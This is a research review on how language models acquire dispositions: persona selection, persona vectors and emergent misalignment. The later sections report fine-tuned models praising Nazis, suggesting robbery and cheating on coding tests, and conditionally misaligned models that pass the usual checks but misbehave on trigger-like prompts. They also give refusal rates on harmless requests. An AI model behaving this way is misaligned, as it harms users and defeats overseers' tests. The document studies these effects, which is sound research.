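Anthropic's models look more consistent, since the four larger ones all scored between 69% and 72%. But the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 40%, against different opponents. Haiku was one of 16 models that played each other as well as simple programs, while the larger Claude models were among nine that played only the programs. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and less than 5% after an opponent defected, so its overall rate depends strongly on its opponents.

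Among models that faced the same opponents, whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's cooperated more depends on which models are compared. In one group, the larger Claude models cooperated more than Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and GPT-5.4 (48%). In the other, GPT-4o mini (50%) cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Affonso also compared the words models used to explain their moves. On average, explanations by models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as explanations by models from the same developer. When Anthropic's models were excluded, the ratio was 1.0, so sharing a developer made no difference. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training on a constitution produces more consistent tendencies than other companies' methods, but acknowledges that these data can't identify the cause.

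A simpler explanation is that the Claude models were close in age. All of them were versions 4.5 or 4.6, whereas OpenAI's ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model that played in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, cooperated after at least 40% of its opponents' defections, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Here too, the models faced different opponents, but the Claude models would probably seem much less alike if older ones were included.

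### Other causes of resemblance

Pre-training is the hardest of the other causes to exclude. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared what 16 models wrote about when given no topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.94 between the two GPT-OSS models and 0.93 between two versions of a large Qwen model, one of them built for reasoning. Models within most other families were also alike, with DeepSeek as the exception. Models this closely related share so much of their pre-training and later training that the similarity could come from either stage. In Shao and colleagues' questionnaires, the two GPT models were less alike than the closely matched Claude pair but more alike than the dissimilar Gemini pair.

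Developers also train models on other models' outputs (distillation), which can spread habits from one company to another. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in customer-service agents. It focused on optional actions, such as an extra identity check, because every successful agent has to take the necessary ones. Pairs of models from one developer were 5.9 percentage points more alike in their tool use than a pair from different developers, but this comparison involved only three pairs.

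In its reasoning mode, Moonshot's Kimi K2 agreed with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about optional tools 82.6% of the time, more often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did (81.0%). Opus was slightly closer to Sonnet when Yang and colleagues averaged all three of their measures. They suspect that Kimi inherited habits from Claude, but similar training tasks could also explain the resemblance, and the comparison doesn't reveal what Moonshot trained on.

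A model can inherit another model's behaviour through distillation, which means training on the other model's outputs. In one experiment, after a small Qwen model was trained on 200 records of Claude's work, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to a DeepSeek model fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Distillation can therefore make two companies' models alike even if their alignment methods are not. It may also contribute to habits shared across the industry. When Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, 27 chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries.

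Outsiders usually test a commercial service, which can include more than the model. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had placed around the model. A tester who didn't know about the filter would have concluded that the model itself was cautious. Providers may also add text to a prompt that the tester never sees. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company was inserting a date into prompts and breaking evaluations. A shared filter or hidden instruction could make a company's models behave alike even if their weights were unrelated, and the resemblance would disappear when the company changed the filter or instruction.

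## At which stage of training do dispositions form?

Every commercial model has gone through both pre-training and alignment training, so comparing finished models can't show which stage produced a disposition. Researchers who control the training can find out more by saving copies of a model along the way and examining each one, or by training several models that differ in a single stage.

Alignment training could produce a disposition in three ways. It could create a tendency that has no counterpart in the pre-trained model. It could select one of the characters that the model learned to imitate in pre-training and make it the default. Training on one behaviour should then change several, because the character's other habits would come with it. Or it could suppress rival tendencies until mainly the wanted one shows. The suppressed tendencies should then remain in the finished model, where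 the right intervention could revive them.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, set out the case for selection in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. According to their theory, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. For example, to plausibly continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. They argue that later training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

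To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character. In a strict version of the theory, which they also discuss, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. For a character $c$, a request $x$ and a training answer $y$,

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

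where $P(c)$ is the weight the model gives the character before training. In an invented case, a model gives 90% of its weight to a competent, honest programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. The training example is a piece of code with a security hole. The honest programmer would write such code 0.1% of the time, the careless one 10% and the malicious one 50%. The new weights are 6%, 60% and 34%. The malicious programmer has gained a great deal of weight, which is how the theory explains why training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people.

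By the same arithmetic, if malicious programmers had started out a tenth as common, they would have ended with only about 5% of the weight, and the theory would have explained a harmless result just as well. Nobody can measure these weights in advance, so the theory explains past results more easily than it predicts new ones.

Some evidence is harder to explain both ways. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 19th century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. Rewording the request can also change what a model learns from an answer. Training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly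 harmful if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for such code. The answers are essentially the same, but an obedient assistant would write bad code on request.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that no developer would have trained deliberately. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, describes human-like behaviour as the default rather than something developers must instil. Such behaviour is weaker evidence, because any system trained to imitate human writing would sometimes write as if it were human, even if it did not represent whole characters.

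Behaviour that no person would show may count against the theory. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes in its reasoning, said no in its answer and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. That is possible, but the theory is difficult to refute if human-like behaviour counts as support and any other behaviour can be explained as bad acting. It does make some testable predictions. For example, training a model to protect its system prompt by claiming that it has no such information should make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to say that it can't share the information should not.

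Evidence from inside models suggests that later training reuses much of what a model learned in pre-training. A sparse autoencoder trained on a pre-trained model usually works well on the finished model too, so the two seem to represent concepts in similar ways. However, some features appear only after later training. A 2025 study led by Julian Minder put them at under 1%, but even a small share can matter. They often relate to refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, the kinds of behaviour that alignment training targets. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model learns something new at this stage and that the strict Bayesian version is too strong. They add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

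### What might lie outside the persona

Even if later training selects a character, something else in the model could influence behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities without committing to any.

| View | What drives behaviour | Would understanding the Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The model only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it | Yes |
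| Router | A simple mechanism chooses which character answers, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part | Only if the actor stays in character |
| Narrative | The model continues a story in which the Assistant may, for example, become corrupted | No |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a mask) | The model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them | No |

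The router is the least intuitive of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. A developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, but the user still gets a false impression, and a test for signs of lying in the Assistant might not detect this.

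One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the text a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss decided which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get. Heads meant answering a question about the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

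The preference therefore came from later training and influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Supporters of every view can explain this. On the shoggoth view, the model itself acquired the preference, and on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits spread to other characters. Training may also have taught the model to avoid harmful text wherever it occurs. When, outside any conversation, Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

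### Will more reinforcement learning weaken the persona?

Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. Networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess by reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect language models to reuse their characters, because a model that can already simulate many people with goals needs to change less to become a helpful Assistant than to develop a new kind of agency. They also mention the common view that later training mainly draws out existing abilities, but the evidence for this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

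Critics of the approach doubt that reuse will continue. One of them argues against it in the comments on *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. The critic considers a model that produces many chains of reasoning and is rewarded for the best ones. In this scenario, the best chains are the least like anything a person has written, so the reward strengthens new circuits at the expense of those that imitate people. The critic argues that after enough of this training, there is no reason to expect the model to resemble a person with the original Assistant's character.

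A defender in the same discussion replies that rewarding good reasoning also strengthens human traits such as diligence. In this view, the new circuits mostly add skill, the goal still comes from the user, and developers can alternate this training with character training. Marks and colleagues concede that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their theory. They report that the theory didn't seem to become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially expanded such training, but they didn't measure this.

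### How researchers compute a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They give researchers a way to look for a trait inside a model at any stage of training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Write instructions that bring out a trait, such as evil, and others that bring out its opposite, such as being harmless.
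2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, for 100 answers per trait.
3. Use a second language model to score every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard those that score too low on either.
4. Average the activations in one layer over the words of each remaining answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract.

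In symbols, the persona vector for trait $\tau$ in layer $l$ is

$$v_{\tau,l} = \bar{h}^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar{h}^{-}_{\tau,l}$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average with its opposite. If each token had two numbers instead of thousands, averages of (5, 2) for evil answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones would give the vector (4, 0). The second number is the same in both groups, so it drops out.

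To check that the direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model along it:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_{\tau,l}}{\lVert v_{\tau,l} \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert v_{\tau,l} \rVert$ scales the vector to length 1, $\mu_l$ is the typical size of the activations in that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. Activation sizes change during training, so including $\mu_l$ makes the strength comparable across stages. Developers can also use these vectors to monitor a trait or weaken it without retraining the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

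The original method relies on a system prompt, which a model fresh from pre-training hasn't learned to follow, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a fictional person instead. For example, they told the model that Alex acts with intent to cause harm and had it continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

### How early the directions appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 published copies of OLMo-3 7B, saved at different points in its pre-training. In each, they looked for vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, which is still more than ten billion tokens. The vectors may exist even earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent sentences.

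The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour requires more understanding. The vectors also kept changing during training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, although this is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, vectors from early copies of the model could steer the finished chat model. The general findings also held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and methods.

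The chat version of OLMo-3 went through three further training stages, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the early vectors after each one. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the rudeness vector's effect. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced the effects only slightly further.

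The different data in each stage may explain these results. The fine-tuning examples are polite, which directly counters rudeness, but they include no harmful answers marked as wrong. DPO also uses rejected answers, so it can train the model specifically against harm and flattery. However, the developers applied the stages in a fixed order with different data in each, so the results can't show whether DPO itself, its examples or its position after fine-tuning made the difference.

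Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume". There is good evidence that later training suppresses traits, because the early vectors still worked on the finished model, only less strongly. But the researchers obtained the vectors by asking for an evil character, so the vectors show that a model can portray a trait, not that it tends to. The four traits are also common in human writing, so finding them early doesn't show where a less common tendency, such as refusing a request because one is an AI, would come from.

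### Adding a character to the pre-training text

If later training can only choose among existing characters, adding a good one to the pre-training text should improve the resulting assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found that more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pre-training data led to a better-behaved assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues went further by having the desired character comment on the pre-training text.

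The researchers had another model judge documents by the principles of a written constitution, in short first-person reflections averaging 53 tokens. They inserted these reflections into about 10% of the pre-training documents, choosing every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training text. A special marker before each one signalled a change of speaker.

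The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters:

- Vanilla: ordinary pre-training, with no reflections.
- Filtered: no learning from the harmful documents.
- Early: reflections throughout pre-training.
- Late: the same reflections, but only in the final phase of pre-training.
- Both: reflections throughout and again in the final phase.

The early and late models learned from the same tokens, so any difference between them should come from timing. All five models then received the same fine-tuning on answers that followed the constitution.

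Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas not covered in training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The early model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the vanilla model and 19 points less often than the late one. The early model and the one with both sets of reflections also followed the constitution best and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three models ranked learning and creativity highest. Filtering out harmful text gave no such improvement, so the benefit came from adding a good example.

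The late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one, so a developer can apparently add refusals towards the end of pre-training even when values need to come earlier.

Minder and colleagues also tested the link between the character and the Assistant. When they fine-tuned the early model on ordinary answers instead of matching ones, its advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Putting a character into the pre-training text therefore wasn't enough, and later training also had to connect it to the Assistant. They then removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the fine-tuning data, repeating this for five articles. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the vanilla model, which had never seen the article, never cited it. Some of what the Assistant expressed had therefore come from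 pre-training alone.

These results are good evidence that pre-training influences which values a model ends up with, and the fine-tuning result also fits selection. The experiments don't establish Minder and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that later training can't install values a model didn't learn in pre-training. They used only supervised fine-tuning at that stage, and preference training or reinforcement learning might have had a larger effect. They also measured values by the probability each model gave to the listed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The effect may depend strongly on scale. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a fifth of the text, the early model scored only about 2 points higher than the vanilla one on the dilemmas. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, it could be large in commercial models, but nobody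 has tested this.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Selection also implies that a little training on one kind of behaviour should change others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with safety training in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions. Three represented ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which emphasises good character. The fourth described an agent that defers to human authority.

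For each constitution, another language model criticised and revised unsafe answers according to the constitution's principles. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a broad model on 500 revised answers covering many kinds of harm, plus 500 ordinary helpful ones. They instead trained two narrow models on 500 revised answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. To test whether safety spread to other kinds of harm, they removed any harassment example that also involved weapons and any illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation.

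All the narrow models became much safer, both in general and in these excluded categories. The least safe, the subordinate model trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original, but at least a third of its answers were still harmful. The narrow models were also less safe than the broad ones. The constitutions ranked differently too, with virtue ethics producing the safest broad model and consequentialism the safest model trained on harassment alone.

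The models might have improved this broadly just by learning to refuse anything that sounded harmful. To test this, Del Pinal and colleagues asked each model whether it endorsed 360 statements about ethics. If the models had learned only to refuse, their answers should have been similar across the four constitutions. Instead, the consequentialist models agreed more with consequentialist statements, and the deontological models agreed more with statements about duty, even after narrow training.

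Each model received a score from 2 to 8 for how strongly it matched its intended ethics, compared with its other scores and with the other models. Random ranks would give an average score of 5.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialism | 8 | 7 |
| Deontology | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The subordinate models therefore did no better than chance, partly because the broad one hedged a great deal. The top scores for virtue ethics are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the original model already agreed with those statements. The consequentialist and deontological results are the best evidence for selection. A few hundred answers about harassment could hardly teach a model what a moral theory is, so it probably drew on ideas from pre-training.

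But endorsing a statement is a self-report, and Han and colleagues found that self-reports can change without a matching change in behaviour. The revised answers may also have used each theory's vocabulary, which the models could have learned to repeat. Del Pinal and colleagues also propose that any ethical outlook may spread less reliably if pre-training text represents it poorly, but they didn't vary the pre-training text to test this.

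### Training a chosen character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the character training that companies use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. For each character they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

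Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests while playing the character, and the smaller model answered them normally. DPO then trained the smaller model towards the larger model's answers. In the second, the smaller model generated its own training data. It wrote 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself and 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopaedia-style biography.

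To avoid relying on self-reports, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer an ordinary request in that style without naming the trait. They then used GLM to infer the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players from their wins and losses. Before training on the loving character, the three models tended to choose different traits. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious. The average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.87 after it.

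This is strong evidence that later training can override a model's earlier preferences, but it doesn't show that training brought out the same character already present in each model. All three learned from GLM's portrayal of the loving character, so part of their agreement could come from distillation. GLM was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues recognise that this could make the evaluation circular.

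They also observed that training weakened opposing traits, such as arrogance in the loving models, although the written statements described only desired behaviour. They take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the character. Some traits had to lose ground because Elo ratings raise one trait only by lowering another, but the scoring alone does not explain why the losing traits tended to be natural opposites of the desired ones. DPO may have contributed directly, since it trained the models to avoid their normal answers.

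When a prompt told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, a classifier could still recognise the trained characters more reliably than characters assigned by a system prompt. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued after the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score on the continuation was 0.66 to 0.84 after the first training stage and 0.86 to 0.95 after the second. The second stage used only the model's own writing, so the added detail must have come from what it already knew. This fits selection, although the extra practice could also explain the higher scores.

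Most of these tests measured the models' manner. Asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. There is some evidence that training on the harmful character, whose statements called for misleading advice, changed Llama more deeply, since its score on a test of science questions fell from 59% to 42%. None of the tests gave the models tools or long tasks, so they don't show whether a caring model would also act carefully as an agent.

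### Create, select or suppress?

Selection best explains how a small amount of training can change a model's values and manner in many situations. Maiya and colleagues turned one version of a Llama model into a loving companion and another into a saboteur, so pre-training seems to provide a wide range of characters, and later training determines which becomes the default. Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant Axis already corresponds to helpful people in pre-trained models also supports this account.

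Training is better described as suppressing harmful traits than as removing them. Selecting a kind character would not by itself remove the ability to portray a cruel one, and the early vectors could still bring out evil behaviour in OLMo-3 after every stage of training. A developer who sees no such behaviour in a finished model therefore can't conclude that the model is incapable of it.

Creation has the least support. The main evidence for it is the features that appear only after later training and the preference in the coin tosses. It also hasn't had a fair test, because most of these experiments used traits that are common in human writing. Marks and colleagues list some that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. A researcher could try to train such a trait into two models, only one of which had characters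 with that trait in its pre-training data. If both models then showed the trait in unfamiliar tasks, later training would have created a disposition. If only the model with such characters in its pre-training data did, selection would be the better explanation.

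## Do trained dispositions survive further training and hostile prompting?

If alignment training suppresses unwanted tendencies without removing them, later training might bring them back. Companies often fine-tune finished models for new tasks, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. How durable a disposition is depends on how much further training or hostile prompting it takes to undo it, and on how much of the model's other behaviour changes as a result. A few thousand training examples might teach a model to write bad code without affecting its honesty, or they might change its behaviour in every context.

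### Narrow training on bad examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it.

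Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4o then scored the alignment of the models' answers to Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
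| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also scored lower after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from the fine-tuning itself. Most answers can remain acceptable even after harmful training. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), versions of a model trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts.

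Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

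Wang and colleagues also tested whether earlier safety training protects a model. With supervised fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, the version with safety training became less misaligned than the version without. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's.

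Further training can change some kinds of behaviour much more than others. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. The model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its answers to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

### The character behind the change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the 1,000 most promising by steering the model with each. The most influential feature activates mainly on speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

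This supports the persona selection model, because training on bad advice strengthened a character likely to give it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Harmful fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

There is also evidence that these characters contribute to the change during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a small set of persona directions from a model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The finished model gave no broadly misaligned answers, compared with a rate of 27.5% when random directions were removed instead.

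But a single evil character would be too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats why narrow training has such broad effects as an open question.

### Do models lose the ability to play characters?

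Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep each one consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. They had each model answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as 100 characters, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Every character rated each statement from 0 to 5 ten times. They calculated two measures:

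$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \tau_q, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

Here $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings on question $q$, and $Q$ is the set of questions. Susceptibility, $S$, is therefore high when the characters' average ratings differ widely. The term $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average standard deviation of one character's ratings when it answers the same question repeatedly, so robustness, $R$, is high when these ratings vary little.

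After training on insecure code, robustness fell by 75% on average across the four models, meaning that repeated answers varied about four times as much. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The answers also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

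Susceptibility rose by 70% on average, so the characters' average answers moved further apart, even though "collapse" suggests that the characters became more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as a loss of nuance, because characters that use only the ends of the scale can differ greatly without being portrayed well.

Their evidence that the characters became less distinct comes from inside Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1,000 character descriptions, recorded its activations and calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions account for the differences between characters:

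$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4, and if one direction has all the variance, it is 1. In the model's last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model. This fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a point.

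This is weak evidence for a collapse, because it comes from one training run for each kind of code and both runs damaged Qwen3 badly. The coherence of its answers to the open-ended questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after secure code and 51.2 after insecure code. Costa and Vicente also trained Qwen3.5 and a smaller model more gently on harmful advice. Robustness fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice. Harmful data therefore seems to make characters moderately less consistent than harmless data does.

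### Can a little good training reverse the damage?

Emergent misalignment can be as easy to suppress as to produce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model already trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some unwanted behaviour remained more common than before the insecure-code training.

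Rao and colleagues initially found an even faster recovery. Their model returned to good behaviour after 40 examples of safe financial advice and stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but the result shows how an irrelevant difference between two sets of training data can make a disposition look more durable than it is.

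A model that seems to have recovered from misalignment may not have recovered fully. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when a question resembled the insecure-code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

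Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. When Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

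These models have acquired an "if … then" profile. The good examples taught them to behave well in ordinary conversation, which the usual tests measure, without fully changing how they respond on topics close to that of the bad examples. The good examples also tend to reduce misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the bad data. But a low rate of misaligned answers on the usual tests doesn't show that the harmful disposition has gone.

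### Training on beneficial traits

Del Pinal and colleagues found that good behaviour from narrow safety training can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this on a larger scale at OpenAI and examined how well the result lasts. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then generated conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for scoring the answers.

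In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes. The change would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. A good answer avoids the update if possible. Otherwise, it limits the update to a few charging robots and prepares a way to reverse it.

The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations. They trained a baseline model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power. The model trained on beneficial traits scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

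Two further experiments make it less likely that the model had just practised for the tests. When the beneficial conversations were only about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one test, the model gets a programming task it can pass only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, so it still cheated a lot. When the researchers used conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, so the effect depended on rewarding those traits.

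Part of the improvement may reflect greater caution. The trained model refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 13% and 1.5% for the baseline. But among requests that neither model refused, the trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. On tests drawn from real use, it improved by an average of 3.6 points, so the overall figure may overstate the benefit to users.

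### Resistance to hostile prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested both models with prompts meant to make them give harmful health advice. On five tests of physical and mental health, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompts that encouraged careful advice raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trained model wasn't generally less responsive to instructions. It still lost about a quarter of its score under hostile prompts, and the researchers call for tests with stronger attacks.

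Training on traits alone can also protect a small model against harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while altering its activations to push it towards agreeing. They used only 66 personality statements and no harmful requests. The success rate of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak fell to almost zero. The model also refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 53%. A standard method that uses thousands of harmful prompts raised this figure to 99%.

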